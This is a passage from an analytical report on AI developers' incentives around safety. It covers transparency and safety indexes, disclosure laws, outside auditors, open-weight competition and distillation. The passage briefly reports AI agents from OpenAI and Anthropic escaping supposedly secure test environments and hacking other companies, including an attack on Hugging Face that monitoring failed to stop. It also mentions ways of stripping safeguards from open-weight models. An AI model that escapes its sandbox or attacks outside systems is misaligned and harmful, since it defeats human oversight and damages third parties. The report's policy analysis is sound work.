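A careful developer can solve this problem by sending a signal, an action that careless developers would not find worth copying. In the example, a careless developer makes $10 per customer if customers know the truth and $60 if they wrongly believe its model is safe, so it will fake any signal that costs less than $50 per customer. A careful developer makes $20 if customers believe it and could make $10 by giving up on safety, so it will pay less than $10 for a signal. A signal is therefore credible only if it costs a careless developer more than $50 per customer and a careful one less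 than $10.

Advertising fails this test because it costs both developers the same. An audit might pass if it is good enough. Suppose an audit costs $5 per customer and catches half of the unsafe models. A careless developer that takes the audit hoping to pass makes an average of $30 per customer, three times what it would make by being honest. Deterring it would require a further penalty of more than $40 per customer for developers that fail the audit.

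All of this assumes that customers value safety at $50 a year. Even knowing exactly how safe a product is would not make them pay that much for safeguards that mainly protect strangers.

In theory, customers can also learn about a developer's safety from its silence. If developers could prove their safety records at no cost, the one with the best record would publish it, the second best would publish to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, and so on until only the worst stayed silent. In practice, several of the world's largest technology companies decline to answer questions about their models, and there is little sign that customers mind.

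### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed measure of what developers publish is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each piece of information a company makes public in enough detail. Of these indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and energy, 30 cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release.

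The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Only seven did, half as many as the year before, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. The researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic and xAI, from public documents. Two people independently scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by almost ten points. A company's score therefore depends partly on how much effort it puts into the exercise.

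The table gives the results for IBM, which came first, and for seven better-known developers.

| Developer and model | Weights | Total (of 100) | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 | 5 | 4 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | Closed | 46 | 3 | 4 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Closed | 35 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | Open | 32 | 1 | 1 |
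| Meta, Llama 4 | Open | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Open | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Closed | 14 | 0 | 0 |

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Part of this fall comes from changes to the index. Only nine indicators stayed the same, the researchers made several others stricter, and they added four companies that all scored below average. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy used for its 2024 model but not its 2025 one. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

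Developers of open-weight models averaged 50 points and developers of closed models averaged 35. However, two very transparent open-weight companies, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81, while the other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which are much more influential, averaged 30. Much of the open-weight group's lead comes from disclosing more about how its companies build their models. Closed developers did slightly better on safeguards, averaging 2.0 points out of 5 compared with 1.6.

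A transparency score measures how much a company discloses, not how safe its models are. A company earns a point on one indicator, for example, by publishing the level of risk it considers unacceptable, however high that level is. IBM received a near-perfect score, but it reported that its model cost about $10 million to build, which puts the model far from the frontier. Its score therefore doesn't show how a company should handle a more dangerous model. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that examines how models behave as agents. Open-weight models did worst on it, although their developers scored higher on transparency on average.

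The index also offers some evidence that customers can get information when they need it. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that also serve consumers through their own app. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses ask for more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. But none of the four competes mainly on having the most capable model, so they may also have fewer secrets to protect. The largest developers' scores clustered in the middle, which suggests to the researchers that these companies want to avoid a very low score but have little to gain from a high one.

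### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to assess safety practices as well as disclosure. For the July edition, the institute collected evidence on nine developers from public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded each developer in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance centre at Oxford, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing.

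| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
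| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The industry as a whole was weakest on "existential safety", which covers a developer's plans for keeping control of AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The reviewers recommended, among other things, that OpenAI stop letting its leaders overrule its Safety Advisory Group and that Google DeepMind make clear who could halt a release without the chief executive's agreement.

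The letter grades are less precise than they look. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the cut-off for a C+. If all reviewers and areas counted equally, OpenAI would probably have kept its C+ had one reviewer graded it a full letter higher in one area. The reviewers also decided how to weigh different evidence. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the seven reviewers broadly agreed or whether a C is the average of a few Bs and a few Ds.

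The Future of Life Institute is not neutral. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and one of the reviewers, Sneha Revanur, leads a group that also campaigns for regulation. Some criteria reflect values that not everyone shares. For instance, the reviewers treated military work as an emerging harm and marked down Mistral, whose leaders dismiss the most extreme risks. The grades may still be right, but a panel that thought those risks were remote would have graded differently.

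The index also depends heavily on disclosure. Ten of its 37 indicators concern information sharing, and on the others reviewers can give little credit for work that a developer keeps secret. Its results largely agree with the risk and safeguard scores in the transparency index, with Anthropic and OpenAI near the top and xAI near the bottom. But the two indexes draw on much of the same published material, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

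The grades also do not show how a developer will behave under pressure. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding. A month later, OpenAI slowed down GPT-6 Astra. The institute had stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before that decision and the attack on Hugging Face. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use, which gives customers choosing a model another reason for caution.

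### The costs of disclosure

Developers publish much more about what their models can do than about the harm those models might cause. In the transparency index, 12 of 13 companies published capability test results, but only four tested for risks before releasing a model and published the results with it. Wan and colleagues' explanation is that good capability results attract customers, while evidence of risk can help people sue.

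Rivals can also learn from what a developer publishes. Companies may regard their computing power as a competitive advantage, and they reveal the least about it for the models that probably used the most. Disclosing training data carries a legal risk. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case, and every developer in a similar position has a reason not to list its sources.

A candid safety report can also bring a developer bad publicity and give the authorities evidence. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic agents escaped supposedly secure test environments and hacked into other companies. Members of Congress demanded urgent action, and state attorneys general later used OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack in lawsuits. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations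 of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. For OpenAI, the maximum would be about $1.5 billion at its recent rate of revenue. A fine is far from certain, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the law's exemption for research covers this kind of testing.

The investigations would be about the escapes, which harmed other companies, and not about the decision to disclose them. Regulators could hardly ignore a published account of such an attack. But a rival that kept quiet after its agents did the same thing would face no investigation unless someone found out. Suppose a company would be fined $100 million for an incident it reports and has a 20% chance of being caught if it hides the incident. Hiding is then cheaper on average unless the fine for a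 hidden incident is at least $500 million.

Regulators can change this calculation by treating reported incidents more leniently. American aviation authorities, for example, waive penalties for many accidental violations that pilots report promptly. The White House has so far relied more on warnings. Its AI task force told developers in October to report incidents, adding that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

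### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can make a developer's claims more credible by checking them, but they need the developer's permission to test a model before release. The developer also usually decides how long the tests last, which safeguards are on and what the evaluators may publish. Evaluators that publish a harsh report may not get access to the next model.

Developers are often vague about risk testing. In the transparency index, only five of the 13 companies named the outside organisations they hired to test for risks. Google, Meta and xAI did not. Only IBM published enough detail for someone else to repeat its risk tests.

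After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went further and asked the nonprofit METR to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI's request is a fairly credible signal, because a company with more to hide would have had more to lose from an investigation. The signal would be stronger if METR had a right to investigate that OpenAI could not withdraw.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) notes that the agreement is not binding. The companies will also hire their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks similarly paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave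 high ratings to many securities that later failed.

The government could end this dependence by testing models itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft federal law, the SAFE AI Act, that would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. Two competing bills would rely on independent organisations instead.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

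Evaluators also depend on a developer's staff, who know which problems are worth investigating. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and the company and the researchers disagree about why.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI did not say publicly what information was involved.

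Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR during its work on the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced AI possible to monitor. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the researchers wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

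Both accounts could be partly true. People can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly when the work embarrasses it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) treats the case as a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators. Outsiders would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar cases to judge how far each account is true.

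The researchers also wrote that OpenAI's statements about the firings had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Nobody outside the company has measured this, but it could happen whichever side is right about the firings. An employee who does not know exactly what the three did wrong may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this risk by publishing clear rules on what staff may share. The researchers urged it to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

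### Disclosure laws

Three sets of rules now require frontier developers to disclose some of this information, or soon will.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main public documents | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Safety framework | Summary of training data |
| Main reports to the authorities | Serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Serious safety incidents, within 72 hours | Technical documentation and serious incidents |
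| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and the state's attorney general enforces it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The law firm Steptoe says developers must update their frameworks at least once a year and publish a report on each new model by the time they release it. Google published the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after the model, which would probably break this rule today.

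Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check it. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. SB 53 also forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so they can be fined for faking a safety signal. However, $1 million is very little for a company with billions in revenue, and the publicity may deter developers more than the fine. The penalty also has little effect if nobody can detect false statements, and Ziosi thinks California needs to get better at evaluating models itself.

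Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not conversations with a nonprofit evaluator such as METR. It might therefore not have helped the three OpenAI researchers, even if their account is correct.

There is only modest evidence that these laws have changed what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, although some still lacked measurable limits or independent audits. Wan and colleagues note that Google added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, matching the Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the European law. Revising these documents may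 not have changed how anyone tests a model.

Companies that signed the European code scored 11 points higher in the transparency index than those that did not. The code cannot have caused the difference, because it appeared while the researchers were already scoring. More transparent companies were probably more willing to sign. The next edition will be a better test, especially for training data, which most companies barely described in 2025 and must now summarise in public.

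Brookings argues that much of SB 53 turns into law what major companies already claimed to do, so it may mainly keep them from backsliding. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) questions whether a law based on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. A developer could comply by accurately describing weak safeguards.

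Much of the new information will also stay private. The European law requires little public disclosure from developers, and California keeps individual incident reports confidential. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that both laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour confidential disclosure. Private reporting lets a developer admit a fault to a regulator without also telling its rivals and the press. But customers never see these reports, so they cannot help a careful developer charge more for a safer model.

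## Open-weight rivals and closed developers

Anyone can test an open-weight model without its developer's permission. Any company with enough chips can also run the model and sell access to it, so closed developers have to compete with products that cost little more than the hardware and electricity they use. People disagree about whether this makes AI safer. A free rival gives a closed developer reasons to hurry, but it can also make winning less profitable. And nobody can take back a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

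### What a free rival changes

Open-weight models affect closed developers most directly by limiting what they can charge. Suppose a task is worth $10 to a business if a closed model does it and $8 if a slightly worse open-weight model does it. Either model costs $1 to run. Hosting companies compete to sell the open-weight model, so its price is close to $1 and the business gains $7 by using it. The closed developer can then charge at most $3. If the next open-weight model raises the $8 to $9.50, the limit falls to $1.50. The closed developer's profit on the task drops from $2 to 50 cents, although its own model is as good as before.

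A closed developer earns the most from a new model in the months before open-weight models catch up. An extra month of testing uses up a sixth of that time if they take six months to catch up, and a third if they take three. A shorter lead therefore makes early release more attractive and a long delay harder to afford for a developer with large computing bills.

When a closed developer withholds a capability, such as skill at hacking, it prevents less harm if criminals can download an open-weight model with a similar capability, but it still loses legitimate customers.

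But open-weight models also reduce the advantage of being first. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for them because a smaller advantage weakens the race. In Gan's model, the effect depends on which part of a developer's business the free rival takes. Each of the three developers in Gan's baseline requires a safety gain of 8.3% for each month of delay. By Gan's formula, this requirement falls to about 5.8% if open-weight competition halves the prize for winning the race, but rises to about 10.8% if it halves the developer's ordinary business instead. The requirement rises because a developer with a less valuable business has less to lose from a catastrophe. Open-weight models seem most likely to take routine work, for which customers don't need the best model, so they could make the race worse.

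### From OpenAI's founding promise to Llama

When OpenAI began as a nonprofit in December 2015, it announced that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. In a January 2016 email, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". His co-founder Elon Musk agreed. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a dispute with Musk.

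OpenAI first withheld a model on safety grounds in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text. It released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. By then two recent computer science graduates had built and released their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The staged release gave researchers time to study the risks, but it could not keep the capability from others for long.

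OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 in 2020 without releasing its weights. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and training method out of the technical report, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition. His admission is useful because secrecy serves both purposes, and outsiders can rarely tell which one led a developer to withhold details.

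Meta chose to release the weights of its Llama models. It offered the first one to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. Llama 2, released that July, was free for most commercial uses, although companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2024 that giving models away did not reduce Meta's revenue because its business was not selling access to them. He also wanted Meta to avoid depending on a rival's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones.

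### DeepSeek's R1

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Bengio and colleagues note that it performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. DeepSeek published the weights and a paper describing how it trained the model. It charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. A week later DeepSeek's app was the most popular free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

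Sam Altman called R1 impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". Closed developers rarely acknowledge so plainly that a rival has made them hurry. Four days later OpenAI released o3-mini, which gave free ChatGPT users their first access to a reasoning model and cost 63% less than OpenAI's previous small reasoning model. But before R1 came out, Altman had already promised o3-mini within a couple of weeks, so DeepSeek may have had little effect on the release date. DeepSeek's clearest effect was on disclosure. R1 already showed users its full reasoning, and in February OpenAI began to show more of its own models' reasoning.

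Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the low cost of DeepSeek's R1 fitted an existing trend and called for tighter controls on chip exports to China. The Information reported that Meta set up four groups of engineers to study DeepSeek's methods.

DeepSeek's R1 model had weak safeguards. Researchers at Cisco, a network equipment company, tried 50 harmful prompts from a standard test set, and the model blocked none of them. R1 put pressure on closed developers to lower their prices and be more open about their models' reasoning, but because its own safeguards were weak, it gave them no reason to improve theirs.

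### OpenAI and Meta change course

Shortly after R1 appeared, Altman said on Reddit that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though not all his colleagues agreed. He also expected OpenAI to have a smaller lead than in earlier years. In July 2025 the company postponed its first open-weight models since GPT-2 to run more safety tests, because it would not be able to withdraw the weights after release. It released the two models, called gpt-oss, in August.

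OpenAI released GPT-5, a more capable closed model, two days after gpt-oss. It therefore kept its best product closed while competing with Chinese developers for people who wanted open weights.

Meta was moving away from open weights. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that, for safety reasons, the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open source, and its first Muse models were closed. Meta was also spending far more on AI by then, which made giving the results away more costly.

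In August 2026 Meta released the small Muse Glimmer with open weights, and Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of openness. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), he warned of the risks if a few companies, institutions or governments controlled advanced AI. The larger Muse Spark Open followed in October, days after Meta launched its closed Muse Wonder models. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder with GPT-6 Astra and behind only Anthropic's best, but places Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese models from the summer. OpenAI and Meta now both give away models that are less capable than the ones they sell.

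Open-weight developers also race each other. Lambert notes that Mistral and the American start-up Reflection announced their models' scores that week, but Meta published the weights of a better model before either released its own.

### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. For each open-weight model, it counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a combined index of ability to when the open-weight model's weights became public.

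| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The gap between the best open-weight and closed models has not narrowed steadily. Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, was closer to the best closed models than either R1 or Kimi K3 was. The gap also widens between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3, when it was still the best open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

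Other estimates differ, partly because they cover different abilities. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, describes a report by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, which also found the Chinese models drastically cheaper to use. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the best open-weight model it had tested, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models, compared with the six to ten months it measured in 2025.

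Bloomberg Intelligence compared Chinese and American models, whether open or closed, and found that the Chinese ones performed 6% worse in June 2026, down from an average of 10% to 15% worse over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026)). A closed developer cannot work out from that figure how many months its lead will last.

All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI use stronger models internally, so the full technical gap is larger than the public one. The public gap matters more for pricing, because customers can't buy an unreleased model.

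Chinese developers lead in open weights on most measures. Chinese models made up 41% of Hugging Face downloads in the year to July 2026, more than any other country's, according to a report from China's state news agency in Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since one company may download a model many times and another may serve millions of people from a single copy. Lambert finds that Western open-weight models are used much more than Chinese ones of similar size and ability, so buyers seem to care about who made a model as well as how well it performs.

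American developers cite these models as a reason not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports a fear among developers and policymakers that if one country slowed down, China would take the lead. By Raschka's figures, a closed developer that stopped improving its public models for three months would lose its lead over Moonshot if Moonshot kept improving at the same pace.

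### Copying closed models' outputs

Open-weight developers may be catching up partly through distillation of the models they compete with. In distillation, a developer puts a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This can cost far less than working out independently how to produce such answers. Many developers distill their own models, for example to make a smaller and cheaper version, but distilling a rival's model without permission is disputed.

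OpenAI said soon after R1 appeared that it suspected DeepSeek of distillation. In February 2026 it repeated the accusation in a memo to a committee of Congress, and Mahmood described the memo in testimony to the same committee. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

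EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) summarises larger figures that Anthropic published in September. These figures cover periods of different lengths, so the last column of the table gives daily averages.

| Company Anthropic named | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
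| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

These are one company's counts of its rivals' behaviour, and they do not measure how much the answers improved anyone's model. Moonshot made some of the best open-weight models of the year with less than a sixth as many exchanges as Alibaba, so the number of exchanges is a poor guide to what a developer gains. American security agencies went further in a joint advisory in September, quoted by CyberScoop, which called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' AI strategy.

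China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Beijing had already accused American companies of training on Chinese models' outputs (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*). American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*), but the Chinese companies chose to publish those weights.

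The case against Kimi K3 shows how hard such claims are to settle. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5 (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that nobody had produced evidence, and some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Fable 5 came out only about five weeks before Kimi K3, which is enough time to distil some skills late in training but probably not to build most of a model. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on September 30.

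Anthropic has since reported that new safeguards cut the data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%. If so, the next few Chinese models will be a good test of how much distillation matters. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November and was closer to the frontier than Kimi K3 had been, but Moonshot could have collected most of its data before the safeguards were in place.

Kratsios warned in April that distillation can strip out a model's guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), since a developer can copy a model's skills without copying its refusals. Distillation also gives closed developers a reason to hide more of their models' written reasoning, which is especially useful for training a copy. Anthropic reports that distillers now get 10 to 100 times less of this reasoning, and outside researchers who want to check it may get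 less too. In early 2025, by contrast, competition from R1 pushed OpenAI to show more of its models' reasoning.

### How long Anthropic's head start lasted

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. It withheld the model from general sale and, in a programme worth more than $100 million, gave selected partners access so they could repair important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions the objection that Mythos was not so exceptional, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. If those benchmarks reflect real attacks, withholding Mythos protected the public less than Anthropic suggested, because OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5.

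In August Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of exploiting real flaws, it came third among the models Zhipu compared, behind those two. The comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's relative ability, because Fable 5 has safeguards that block some hacking work. But by late September Anthropic was warning that GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos at hacking, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

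Anthropic's warning serves its interest in tighter rules for Chinese rivals, but in making it Anthropic also concedes that its own restricted model, Mythos, is no longer unique. If the warning is right, withholding Mythos gave defenders about five months, which could be very valuable if they used the time to repair software that everyone depends on. Anthropic now has less reason to keep the model restricted, since a determined attacker can use GLM-5.3 instead.

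Zhipu also delayed releasing the weights, but for much less time. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it first gave access to selected partners, and described this in language that echoed Anthropic's programme. They quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed that no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying weights. Zhipu also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. This is some evidence that open-weight developers copy safety practices from closed ones. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the partners had two weeks to test the model before Zhipu published the weights under a licence with almost no restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models.

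### The safety case for each side

Supporters of open weights argue that they let more people find a model's faults. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both tested GLM-5.2, and neither needed Zhipu's permission, as evaluators of a closed model usually would. Bengio and colleagues agree that open weights make people more likely to discover flaws, but add that this isn't guaranteed. Someone has to look for the flaws, and the developer has to respond to what they find.

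Open weights also reduce dependence on one company. A business that has downloaded a model can keep using the same version for years. It would have avoided the faults that made Claude worse in 2025 and OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o. It can also keep sensitive data on its own machines and adapt the model to a language that large developers neglect. But training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so most users will still depend on a few developers for the next version.

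The main argument against open weights is that people can remove the safeguards. They can retrain the model on harmful examples or delete the software that blocks dangerous requests. CAISI notes that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards no matter how well it resists jailbreaks. Few people have both the skill and the motive to do this, but one of them could publish an altered copy for everyone else. Attackers can also practise on an open-weight model unobserved to find weaknesses that similar closed models share.

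The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it once people have downloaded it. Websites such as Hugging Face can delete a dangerous model, which stops casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can share it again. The developer can publish a corrected version, but users may not install it, whereas a closed developer can correct the model for all its customers at once.

One partial remedy is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves less for an attacker to recover. Bengio and colleagues report that models trained this way can resist harmful retraining ten times as well as models with defences added later, though the filtering may make a model less useful. This approach probably works better for biology than for hacking, because a developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses, but much of the knowledge needed to repair software can also be used to break it.

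The developer of a closed model can monitor and correct it, but outsiders largely have to take the developer's word that it does so. Monitoring did not prevent OpenAI's own agents from attacking Hugging Face. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights would have its full abilities without the developer's monitoring, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

Developers of open-weight models often argue that a release adds little danger because similar models are already available. Bengio and colleagues call the added danger marginal risk, and warn that small increases can accumulate. OpenAI's competitor clause relies on much the same argument, so open-weight and closed developers can cite each other as justification.

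Whether the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks depends on what the model can do. If it could not cause serious harm, the benefits are large and it does not matter that the weights cannot be recalled. A single irreversible mistake might outweigh those benefits if the model could help a novice make a pathogen. Most current disputes are about hacking, where the same model helps both defenders and attackers, and the answer depends partly on how fast defenders can fix the vulnerabilities it finds.

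### If every developer shared everything

Gan unexpectedly finds that if every developer in the model published all its capability findings immediately, developers would slow down as much as under a common rule, without anyone forcing them to.

All developers would then work from the same frontier. A developer that did more research would advance its rivals as much as itself, so it could not improve its odds of winning the prize. This lowers the safety gain that developers require for each month of delay by 7.5 percentage points, from 8.3% to 0.8%.

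Sharing also removes the hazard externality. Suppose some extra research would bring a developer three months closer to the end of the race if it kept its findings private. If three developers pool their findings, that research is only a third of the common effort, so it brings all of them forward by one month. The research adds as much danger as before, but the developer gets only a third of the benefit, which exactly offsets its counting only a third of the harm. The safety gain the developer requires falls to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule. Ending the contest without sharing would leave the required gain at 0.75% and the chance of catastrophe at 12%, about twice the chance with full sharing.

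Gan gives three reasons why real releases fall short of this.

- Developers publish late. A developer that publishes after three months has a three-month head start, which in Gan's baseline raises its odds against each rival by about 25%.
- Developers keep some research private, and can gain by speeding up that part.
- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Open-weight releases also differ from Gan's ideal because they reveal a finished model but often not the data and methods behind it. Gan's result also requires every developer to share. When only some do, a closed rival can use their findings and keep its own lead. Distillation forces closed developers to share, but only partly and after a delay.

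Gan's result also doesn't cover misuse. The catastrophe in the model is a loss of control over AI, which becomes less likely as developers slow down. Criminals having access to every new finding would be a separate danger, and it is the main reason people give for keeping weights closed. Gan's result is a good argument that secrecy intensifies the race, but a weak one for publishing the weights of a particular model.

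### What developers test and publish before release

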